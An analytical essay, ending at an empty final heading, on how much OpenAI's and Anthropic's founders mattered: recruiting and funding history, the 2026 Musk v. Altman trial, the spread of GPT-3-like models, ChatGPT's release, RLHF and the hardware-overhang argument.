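Altman was then running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid like people at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

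In this message, Altman worried about who would get there first and didn't mention extinction. A month later he wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement", but he described a safe future as one in which AI gave power to individuals. Musk gave a similar reason at the trial. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that there was "no counterbalance".

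A reader of the archive points out that both men had read *Superintelligence* and had met Bostrom in 2015. They knew the arguments about extinction, which may be why Google's lead bothered them. But someone who had never heard of Bostrom could have written nearly the same email about a monopoly. OpenAI therefore probably needed the AI risk community less than DeepMind did, since DeepMind's founders met their first investor through it.

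Altman also thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. This is in tension with his belief that nobody could stop AI, because if 50 people mattered so much, a good recruiter could do a lot to change where AI was developed, at least for a few years.

That August, Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman discussed the idea over dinner with a handful of others, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic. Brockman writes on his blog that everyone had come with their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of building safe AI for humanity's benefit. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Altman testified he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead.

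### What the recruits turned down

If OpenAI hadn't opened, the people it hired would still have needed jobs. On 21 February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Brockman wanted advice about salaries and listed for Musk what some of those jobs would have paid.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms in cash, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook (a verbal offer) | $275,000 |
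| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 | $275,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $300,000 including bonus |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $275,000 |

The founding team also received 0.25 per cent of YC's stock. Brockman treated 0.12 per cent as equivalent to a $125,000 bonus, so the founders' share was worth roughly $260,000 and their whole package about $535,000. That was less than half of what Facebook had offered Zaremba. Schulman gave up little, if anything. Sutskever seems to have given up the most, since he testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google.

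Without OpenAI, Zaremba would probably have gone to Facebook and Schulman to DeepMind, while Sutskever would have stayed at Google. All of them would still have worked on AI, with more money and mostly with more computers. OpenAI moved talent around in 2015 but added very little to the total. It is much less likely that the same people would have ended up in one place, because competing companies were bidding for them.

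The researchers were hard to recruit together because few people want to leave Google for a lab that nobody else joins, so each had a reason to wait for the others. According to Summify, a site that condenses interviews, Brockman dealt with this "symmetry problem" by taking the researchers he wanted to Napa, California, before anyone had a formal offer. The Knowledge Project's *Greg Brockman* also traces OpenAI's early technical plan to that trip.

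A famous backer who makes each recruit slightly more likely to join might greatly improve a lab's chance of opening. Suppose a lab needs all ten of its recruits, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of saying yes. The chance that it opens is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If the backer raises each person's chance to 95 per cent, the lab's chance rises to about 60 per cent. But if any seven of the ten are enough, the lab opens 88 per cent of the time even without the backer. So how much Musk's name mattered depends on whether OpenAI could have opened without some of the people it wanted.

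DeepMind apparently took the group seriously. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. He said its people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore other offers. Altman's information was second-hand, and he had a reason to alarm Musk. But if it was right, DeepMind was willing to pay to stop these people from working together, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had expected a similar group to form anyway.

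### Without Musk

Musk testified that he came up with the idea and the name for OpenAI, recruited the key people, taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding, according to The Decoder.

The emails support some of this better than the rest. Altman proposed the lab to Musk in May 2015, though they may have discussed it earlier. Musk may well have come up with the name, because three weeks before the launch Brockman wrote that the others were still thinking about names and would love his input. Musk also persuaded them to make the lab independent of YC. Until late November, Altman had planned a nonprofit called YC AI.

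Musk's promise of money mattered more than the money he gave. On 22 November 2015 he told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He wanted to announce $1 billion and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." He gave about $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), less than 4 per cent of the total he had offered to guarantee. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this at trial, Musk said he had started to lose trust in the team around 2017 and had also contributed his reputation and ideas. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes him as saying, "Without me, it would not exist."

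OpenAI could probably have replaced the $38 million Musk gave. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount worth more than Musk's total. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million the following year. In September 2017 Altman thought OpenAI could definitely get tens of millions more in donations. He also said Karnofsky might give perhaps $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

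If Altman could have raised even the original $100 million, it would have covered six years of salaries, but not the cost of computers. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017, and at $300,000 each they would have cost $16.5 million a year.

But these funders were responding to a lab that Musk had already helped to make credible. The recruits in December 2015 had to decide based on his promise, since nobody could know how much he would eventually pay. Altman had asked for his public support that June because it would help with recruiting. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk testified he won Sutskever over while Google's founders repeatedly tried to keep him. The emails suggest that Musk and Altman shared the recruiting. On the day of the launch, Musk had to ask Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman told him that he had.

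Musk's fear of DeepMind also affected OpenAI's spending. He had asked for a significant result within six to nine months, and when Brockman asked in February 2016 whether to hold firm on salaries, Musk told him to go higher and do whatever it took. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that it would be really bad news if a lab with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. A calmer donor might have let Brockman keep pay flat and lose some candidates.

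Once OpenAI existed, it could raise money without Musk, who left the board in February 2018. That December he put its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Three months later OpenAI had its capped-profit company and a first round led by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the investor Vinod Khosla, and it was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. OpenAI did need money on the scale Musk described, but he was wrong that only he could supply it.

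Altman's testimony about Musk's departure gives evidence both for and against OpenAI having depended on Musk. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes Altman saying the departure raised questions about OpenAI's funding. But ABC7 News reports that he also said Musk had demotivated key researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale improved when Musk left.

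The trial settled none of this. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that summer that his company xAI had already taken a separate trade secrets case to the appeals court. The testimony is still useful, but it came from people with billions of dollars and their reputations at stake.

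If Musk had said no in the autumn of 2015, OpenAI would most likely have been a smaller lab attached to YC, with about a tenth of the announced money and less chance of recruiting Sutskever. It might have grown slowly, or Google and Facebook might have hired its staff away within a year or two. If he had instead dropped out in 2017, OpenAI would probably have ended up much as it did.

### Without Altman

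Without Altman in May 2015, there would have been no proposal, no dinner and no YC stock, which made up about half of the founders' pay. Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind and was plainly worried about it, might have started a lab on his own. He didn't announce xAI until 2023, eight years after Altman's email, but this is weak evidence that he needed someone to push him, since he had OpenAI for the first part of that time and an AI team at Tesla afterwards. Brockman was also ready to leave his job at the payments company Stripe, so some of the group might have come together later, but without the person who was talking to both the funders and the researchers.

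The best evidence about Altman comes from 2017. That June and July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed far more computing power and could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations would not cover that, so the founders agreed to create a for-profit company and then fought over who would run it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and the others came close to accepting.

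On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman to explain why they had changed their minds. They said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's terms gave him a way to become the dictator. They thought the nonprofit had worked because Musk and Altman were both in it and Altman had acted as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They admitted that Altman had held firm over who would control AGI in the long run, while they had been willing to drop the question. Musk ended the talks within minutes.

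They probably meant this praise, because the same letter told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they weren't sure AGI was his main motive. They also knew his rival would read it. So without Altman, OpenAI would quite likely have become a company controlled by Musk in the autumn of 2017. Its staff might then have left. After the talks failed, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla with a budget of $1 billion, and the team didn't want to work there.

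OpenAI also needed Altman to find funding to replace Musk's. Over the following year he abandoned a plan to sell a digital currency, after members of the safety team objected and Musk refused to support it. He then worked out the capped return that brought in Hoffman, Khosla and eventually Microsoft. Other people could have raised money by then, since Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that there was a "very large appetite" among investors. But Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, although they understood the technical work, they didn't know how decisions about structure would play out, whereas Altman had always had an answer.

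OpenAI's survival therefore depended more on Altman than on Musk, and Altman became even harder to replace after 2017. That doesn't mean he was good for the company's safety orientation, and the Amodeis later concluded that he was not.

### Without Sutskever

Brockman recalls that after the dinner he and Altman began to assemble a team but lacked "an AI technical visionary". Sutskever took that role. He had helped to build the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, and other researchers wanted to work with him. When Musk heard about DeepMind's counteroffers, he asked first about Sutskever.

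If Sutskever had refused on the last day, OpenAI would probably still have opened, because other good scientists had already accepted, including Schulman, Zaremba, Diederik Kingma and Andrej Karpathy. But he would have been hard to replace. Two months later, Brockman named only two scientists of the very highest rank whom OpenAI didn't have: Alex Graves, whom he called a DeepMind loyalist, and Goodfellow, who did join but had returned to Google by January 2018. A refusal in the summer of 2015 would have done more damage, because Sutskever could not then have helped to attract the others.

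His refusal would have set back OpenAI much more than AI as a whole. In July 2017 he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. At Google he would have had access to more hardware than at OpenAI, although he would have had to compete with his colleagues for it.

Sutskever was also the founder who argued most insistently for scale, telling Musk in June 2017 that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. But other people were reaching similar conclusions. Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that computing power was probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He had overlapped with Sutskever at OpenAI, so his agreement isn't independent evidence, but he was persuaded enough to repeat the argument to an employer who might spend money on it.

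At its founding, OpenAI came close to needing all three of Musk, Sutskever and Altman. The scientists would have been hard to gather without Musk's promise, the promise would have meant little without a scientist like Sutskever, and Altman brought the two together. Each of the three could in principle have been replaced, but anyone looking for a substitute had only a few months and was bidding against DeepMind.

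### A lab can keep out its own substitutes

OpenAI may be the reason nobody founded a similar lab between 2015 and 2020. Once it existed, a researcher who worried about Google, or a donor who wanted to pay for safe AGI, had an obvious place to go. So the lack of a second lab doesn't show that nobody else was likely to start one without OpenAI.

Labs have also discouraged newcomers on purpose. If Altman was right, DeepMind did so in 2015 when it tried to outbid OpenAI for OpenAI's founding staff. By 1 October 2022 OpenAI was the established lab, and Altman was making similar plans. In the email to his board that Willison quotes, he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, which he hoped would discourage rivals and their funders. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", meaning Stability AI, the company behind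 an image generator that anyone could download.

Altman would hardly have needed to stop rivals if he had believed that nobody would replace OpenAI. So the email is evidence that substitutes existed by 2022, and that an established lab could hope to keep them from getting funding. It doesn't show that the tactic would have worked, since a free model would also have given newcomers something to build on. OpenAI doesn't appear to have carried out the plan, because Altman said in February 2025 that it had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing its models.

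The small number of AGI labs before 2021 is therefore poor evidence that their founders were unusual. Other people may have been willing to start one, and if OpenAI had never existed, someone might have founded a replacement fairly quickly, even though nobody did in reality.

### Why the Amodeis left

Anthropic's founders wanted to scale up language models. Dario Amodei, who became OpenAI's vice-president of research, had been among the strongest advocates of scaling them quickly. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, he argued that OpenAI should make GPT-3 as large as possible and then not release it immediately, so that its lead would give it time for safety work. Instead, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

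Hao reports that the group objected to how Altman made such decisions. They thought he had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting dissenters believe they still had a say. The Amodeis described his behaviour to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Dario Amodei and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out and left only after the attempt failed, according to three people familiar with it cited in a New York Times report that Willison quotes.

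So Anthropic was apparently its founders' second choice. If the board had agreed, they would have stayed and perhaps run OpenAI. Hao thinks the split was about power as well as safety, because Dario Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The two motives are hard to separate, because someone who believes the wrong person is in charge of a dangerous technology will naturally want to be in charge instead. Musk and Altman had felt the same way about Hassabis.

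The departure from OpenAI depended heavily on Dario Amodei. He first raised the idea with Jared Kaplan, a close friend and former roommate who worked part time at OpenAI, and then with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and a small group who shared his views on safety. Without him, several of them might have resigned one by one, but there is no sign that anyone else would have led them out together. Without Clark or Olah, the new company would have been weaker but would still have been founded. Daniela Amodei's importance is harder to judge. She became Anthropic's president. Her brother might have found someone else to run its business, but few candidates would have had both his trust and the group's.

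Anthropic also depended on Altman, because a chief executive who was equally enthusiastic about scaling but treated his colleagues better might have kept all seven founders at OpenAI.

### The first money

Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first round of $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested. In June 2015, Altman had listed Moskovitz among the five people he wanted to govern OpenAI. Moskovitz was also the main donor to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, led a second round of $580 million.

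Anthropic therefore relied more on risk-minded investors than either older lab did. Thiel backed DeepMind as a contrarian bet, and Hoffman and Khosla were ordinary technology investors with an unusual cap on their returns. If Tallinn and Bankman-Fried hadn't funded Anthropic, other investors probably would have by 2023. The venture firm Spark Capital invested that year, and Amazon later put in $8 billion. The founders had a strong case for funding even in 2021, because most of them had worked on GPT-3 or the research behind it. But an ordinary venture firm might have insisted on earlier products or more say over the company.

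They also had to hurry, because their work on scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power, had convinced them that the cost of competing would keep rising. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock". Sutskever had already written in 2017 that a competitive computer cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger than before, and that university labs could no longer keep up with Google.

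The rising price of matching the leading lab weakens the argument that cheaper chips make founders easier to replace, even though any given experiment gets cheaper each year. In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic said it would need $1 billion over the next 18 months for its next frontier model, about eight times its entire first round. A group that left OpenAI in 2023 would have found investors much keener, because ChatGPT had shown that there was money to be made, but it would also have needed to raise far more.

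### Inside OpenAI, at Google or nowhere

If the seven hadn't founded Anthropic, the simplest assumption is that they would have stayed at OpenAI for a while. OpenAI had a Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, and they were already using it for the kind of work they later did at Anthropic. They would probably have built GPT-3's successors there, and Olah would have kept trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, so the technical research would have changed little at first.

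They would probably have had little influence over its use. Dario Amodei had been in charge of research and had raised his concerns with individual directors, but he still lost the argument over GPT-3, and there is little reason to think he would have won the next one. Some of the group would probably have given up and left within a few years, as Sutskever did in 2024 after the board's attempt to remove Altman failed.

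Google was the next most likely destination. Dario Amodei, Olah and Tom Brown had worked at Google Brain, and Geoffrey Irving had already gone from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind, where he helped start its work on large language models. Seven people might have had a larger effect than he did. But Hao writes that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, couldn't persuade the company's leaders to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. The group might have spent two years making the same request. They would also have worked for the company that OpenAI's founders had set out to counter, with no more control than they had under Altman.

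Some of them might have stopped training large models. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, also left in early 2021. He started the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that began with theoretical work. His choice shows that someone worried about safety had options other than founding a frontier lab. It is weaker evidence about what Kaplan and Brown would have done, since their skills were in building large models and they would have had little to do at an institute without them.

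Most of the research would therefore probably have been done without Anthropic. OpenAI would have had one fewer serious competitor and more internal critics, at least until those critics lost patience. If they had then left together in 2023 or 2024, they would have founded something like Anthropic about three years late.

### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

All of this assumes that OpenAI existed. Anthropic's founders met or worked together there, learned to build large models there and developed their grievance there. Investors trusted them because of their work at OpenAI. OpenAI's founding in turn depended on DeepMind, since Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google and Musk, judging by what he wrote, was very worried about DeepMind's progress. Whether each company needed its founders therefore depends on how far back we start the counterfactual.

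| What we remove | What still exists | Where Anthropic's founders probably work |
|---|---|---|
| The Amodeis' decision to leave, 2020 | DeepMind and OpenAI | OpenAI, at least for a few years |
| OpenAI, 2015 | DeepMind and Google Brain | Google, universities or other companies |
| DeepMind, 2010 | Google Brain and Facebook's lab | The same, unless someone starts another AGI lab |

Through such a chain, Hassabis could have had a large effect on whether Anthropic exists without ever employing its founders. For example, with invented figures, suppose that an OpenAI-like lab would have had a 50 per cent chance of opening by 2016 without DeepMind, and that an Anthropic-like lab has a 60 per cent chance of following if there is an OpenAI to leave and a 5 per cent chance if there isn't. Then the chance of something like Anthropic without DeepMind is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 33 per cent.

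The sign of an effect can also change with the starting date. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent with neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, 13 per cent with OpenAI alone, and 12 per cent with both. Two people who accept these numbers would still argue if they started from different years. Someone who starts in 2020 will correctly say that Anthropic's founders lowered the risk by one percentage point, while someone who starts in 2015 will correctly say that the two foundings together raised it by two.

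When asking whether Anthropic's founders should have left OpenAI, it is right to start in 2020, because changing only that decision leaves OpenAI's earlier history alone. But they had been at OpenAI for years by then, and Dario Amodei was at the dinner where its founders first discussed the lab. To judge their whole effect, we also have to count what they did for OpenAI, including their part in building GPT-3.

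## How far the founders changed the pace of AI

Opening a lab early speeds up AI only if the lab does something that others would have done later. The acceleration is how much later they would have done it. OpenAI may have sped up AI in this way three times. It built GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers turned RLHF into a practical way to train chatbots, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

These delays overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. Suppose that without OpenAI, other companies would have been willing to release a chatbot six months after ChatGPT's actual release, but would not have had a good enough model until a year after ChatGPT's release. The chatbot would then have come a year late, not eighteen months.

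### The bet on larger models

GPT-1 was mainly the work of Sutskever and his colleague Alec Radford. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei then pushed to scale it up into GPT-2 and GPT-3. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document, never released, in favour of the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that computing power matters more to AI progress than clever new methods.

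Amodei also had a safety argument for scaling. In 2019 he told Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving, who was then at OpenAI and supported him, had struggled to get small models to follow instructions and decided to try stronger ones. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI, so even the people there who worried about AI disagreed about whether to scale.

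In the 2020 scaling-laws paper, Amodei's team found that each tenfold increase in computing power cut a model's error in predicting text by about the same percentage. A company could now train a few small models, extend the trend and estimate how good a large one would be before paying for it. This made it less risky to spend millions of dollars on one training run.

Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He first cited it as a result Amodei had been unwilling to hold back, but retracted this after a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another commenter had heard second-hand that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

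OpenAI would probably have built larger models without Amodei, though perhaps more slowly, because Sutskever had been arguing for more computing power since 2017. The idea had much less support outside OpenAI. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued on similar grounds in a 2019 talk there that AGI was about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was convinced. As far as he recalls, the only people there working on language were training characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions.

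Irving answered DeepMind's doubts about learning from language alone with "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI and reproduced for his new colleagues. He argued that people learn from contact with the world and record what they learn in language, so a model can get much of that knowledge from text. Mallaby, in a passage that Ngo quotes, adds that Irving knew OpenAI already had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, although he couldn't say so. Irving then helped to start DeepMind's Gopher model.

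### How long the others took

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, examines how GPT-3's capabilities had spread to other developers by late 2022. Cottier looked at nine models, including GPT-3, and recorded who built each one, when, and at what cost. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it learned by predicting text and used at least 10^23 arithmetic operations in training. To count as a replication, it also had to have the same design as GPT-3 and score within 2 per cent of it on the same tests.

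DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried to replicate GPT-3 without success. By the time Meta released OPT-175B, replicating GPT-3 had become much cheaper, according to Cottier's central estimates.

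| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run cost about one-seventh as much, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Even so, Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company or government lab had built a GPT-3-like model on its own by then. For most groups, the main obstacle was the cost of computing.

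Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build models like GPT-3, but hadn't realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. This fits Sutskever's 2017 estimate that Google Brain had an enormous lead in graphics chips. Insights like these are hard to reach first, but other labs can easily copy them. Cottier found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do had sped up the development of similar models more than anything else.

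He also estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published the GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers, someone else would have discovered either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities in about six months. He put a 90 per cent chance on it taking between one and 18 months. This is probably the most careful estimate anyone has made, but he made it by assuming that nearly everything else about OpenAI stayed the same. In his scenario, GPT-2 is still public, and Irving is still at DeepMind with what he learned at OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Google would have had no GPT-2 to learn from, and nobody would have told DeepMind that it was behind.

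For the same reason, the seven months between GPT-3 and Gopher are a poor guide to how fast an independent competitor would have been. Cottier dates the other GPT-3-like models from May 2021 onwards, at least a year after GPT-3. Irving may therefore have saved DeepMind about five months, although DeepMind might have been faster than the others anyway.

DeepMind also helped its competitors once it had joined in. In 2022 it published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of text the model is trained on. Cottier calculates that this cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third of what it had been.

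The labs also slowed one another down by delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, both partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. He thinks the delays probably slowed other developers significantly. A lab run by people who did not fear AI might have published sooner, or might have kept its results secret for commercial reasons.

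### ChatGPT and the next chatbot

Other companies besides OpenAI had chatbots in late 2022. Anthropic had an early version of Claude, and Irving's team at DeepMind had built Sparrow. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that Schulman had worked on and that could look things up online. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

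The technology was available, but most of the companies that had it didn't want to release it. *Book review* notes that AI companies seemed fairly cautious about new models at the time. According to a commenter on Ngo's post, Amodei has said that Anthropic held Claude back for fear of accelerating the race, though the commenter would have liked to hear this from someone with less of a stake in it. DeepMind also worried about its reputation. A former member of its communications and policy staff recalls that it wanted either positive attention or none, and that a controversy would bring a stern email or a meeting. Such a company was unlikely to release a chatbot that the public could provoke into saying something appalling.

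OpenAI would probably have released a similar product within months even if the false rumour about Anthropic hadn't hurried it. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 and would have wanted some way for people to use the model. The rumour may therefore have brought the boom forward by only three or four months.

It is harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had decided not to release a chatbot. Each company was holding back partly because the others were, so one release was enough to end everyone's caution. Suppose five companies had a chatbot and each had a one-in-five chance of releasing it in any given year. The chance that at least one would do so within a year is 1 - 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. With only two such companies, it falls to 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether OpenAI held back or never existed. If it had only held back, Anthropic,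 Google and smaller companies such as Stability AI could still have released a chatbot. If OpenAI had never existed, neither would Anthropic, and Google would have had less reason to hurry.

The next chatbot would probably have attracted a similar number of users. The commenter who described Anthropic's decision thinks that if Anthropic had released its chatbot first, his grandmother would now be using Claude. But a cautious release by Google, with a waiting list and many restrictions, might have alarmed its competitors less. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's view that the "incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime."

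### Whether RLHF mattered

A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions. The simplest fix is supervised learning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF goes further by having people compare several of the model's answers and training a second model to predict which ones they will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model by trial and error until its answers get high scores from the second.

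Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would lead to ways of supervising more capable systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after ChatGPT came out, he stood by this work but said not all research on RLHF was worthwhile. He thought RLHF mattered little to the labs' revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well.

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is too strong, because ChatGPT also had WebGPT's question-and-answer format, and OpenAI let anyone use it for free. He also guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. But that money might well have come a year later without ChatGPT.

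Ngo thinks an experiment by OpenAI undermines Christiano's case. Human raters preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ngo accuses Christiano of ignoring this result, even though Christiano co-wrote the paper that reported it.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The RLHF model was trained to please the same kind of raters who then judged it, so Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks it probably overfitted to their particular tastes. Ngo now accepts that this could greatly reduce its advantage. The larger model's training also matters. OpenAI's announcement calls that model simply GPT-3, but Ngo, citing a chart in the paper, says it had already had supervised training. If so, the experiment directly tests Christiano's claim that imitation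 works nearly as well. Otherwise, it shows only that a model trained to follow instructions follows them better than one that isn't.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that RLHF mattered. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in early 2023, and according to Ngo it had not been trained with RLHF. Hassabis, who had expected Sparrow to fail because the method "seemed too easy", later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Neither is a controlled comparison, but together they make it unlikely that imitation alone would have worked as well.

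Christiano may still have made little difference, because others would probably have developed RLHF without him. One reply to his post notes that Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so he would probably have tried RLHF or something equally good. This is a better defence of Christiano than the claim about imitation, but it doesn't extend to the wider group of people who worried about AI, because Schulman co-founded OpenAI and researchers concerned with alignment led the early RLHF work at all three labs. Without that whole group, other companies would probably have relied on supervised learning for longer, and their first chatbots would have been worse.

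### Does an early start prevent a later jump?

Some people who accept that the labs sped up AI think this made it safer, because an early start uses up an overhang before it can cause a sudden jump. Christiano compared neglected opportunities to improve language models to "dry tinder". He said he would much rather the training runs for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that has spent $1 billion can soon find another $9 billion and make a sudden leap, whereas one that has already spent $10 billion will struggle to find $90 billion more.

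A commenter who defended the argument against Ngo said that an early start makes powerful AI arrive sooner but slows progress at each level of capability. The commenter thought the months when models are nearly dangerous are the most valuable, because researchers and governments then have something concrete to work on.

Suppose an early starter's training compute grows fivefold a year. A late starter begins two years later with 1/25 as much compute, but its compute grows tenfold a year because the chips and methods already exist.

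| Years since the late start | Early starter | Late starter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 | 25-fold |
| 1 | 125 | 10 | 12.5-fold |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 6.3-fold |
| 3 | 3,125 | 1,000 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 15,625 | 10,000 | 1.6-fold |

The gap halves every year, so the late starter catches up when 2^t = 25, which is after about 4.6 years.

Now suppose models become nearly dangerous at 100 units of compute and dangerous at 10,000. The early starter reaches these levels 2.9 and 5.7 years after it begins, so people have 2.9 years with nearly dangerous models. The late starter reaches them four and six years after the same date, so people have two years. The delay gives people about 1.1 more years before models become nearly dangerous and about 0.9 fewer years with nearly dangerous models, and it postpones dangerous models by about three months. Someone who thinks a year with nearly dangerous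 models is worth more than about 1.3 years without them should prefer the early start.

But the result depends heavily on the late starter's growth rate. At sixfold growth a year instead of tenfold, catching up would take nearly 18 years. Tenfold growth is possible while training runs are small, because a company can use chips that others have already bought, but it becomes much harder later. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, companies ran out of chips when they tried to keep scaling. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A run 100 times larger would need about 800,000 next-generation chips, and one estimate put OpenAI's whole stock at about 500,000.

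Ngo objects that people who feared AI used overhang to justify speeding up whatever they wanted to work on. Some people improved algorithms while others attracted investment, and each group assumed that something else would limit progress later. Ngo calls this reasoning a "bottleneck of the gaps". If the groups together speed up everything, nothing is left to limit progress. Hardware was the most plausible limit, but early success led companies to pay for far more of it. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

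Altman is Ngo's clearest example. Altman argued in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce a hardware overhang, and Ngo, who worked for him, took this seriously. Ngo stopped trusting Altman after hearing that he planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the stock of hardware that faster progress was supposed to use up.

Ngo adds that many people who used the overhang argument now expect AI systems to improve their own software rapidly without more chips. If they are right, using up the spare hardware early only brought that rapid improvement closer. The commenter who defended the argument replied that the improvement would still be slower with fewer chips. Another commenter answered that it now looks likely to come just as investment in chips is growing fastest, about the worst possible time.

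The second commenter's argument is more convincing. The overhang argument works best for GPT-3, which used a tiny share of the world's chips. It is much weaker for ChatGPT, because the boom that followed paid for many chips that nobody would otherwise have made. Without the labs, a late starter would therefore have had fewer spare chips to use.

### The size of the whole effect

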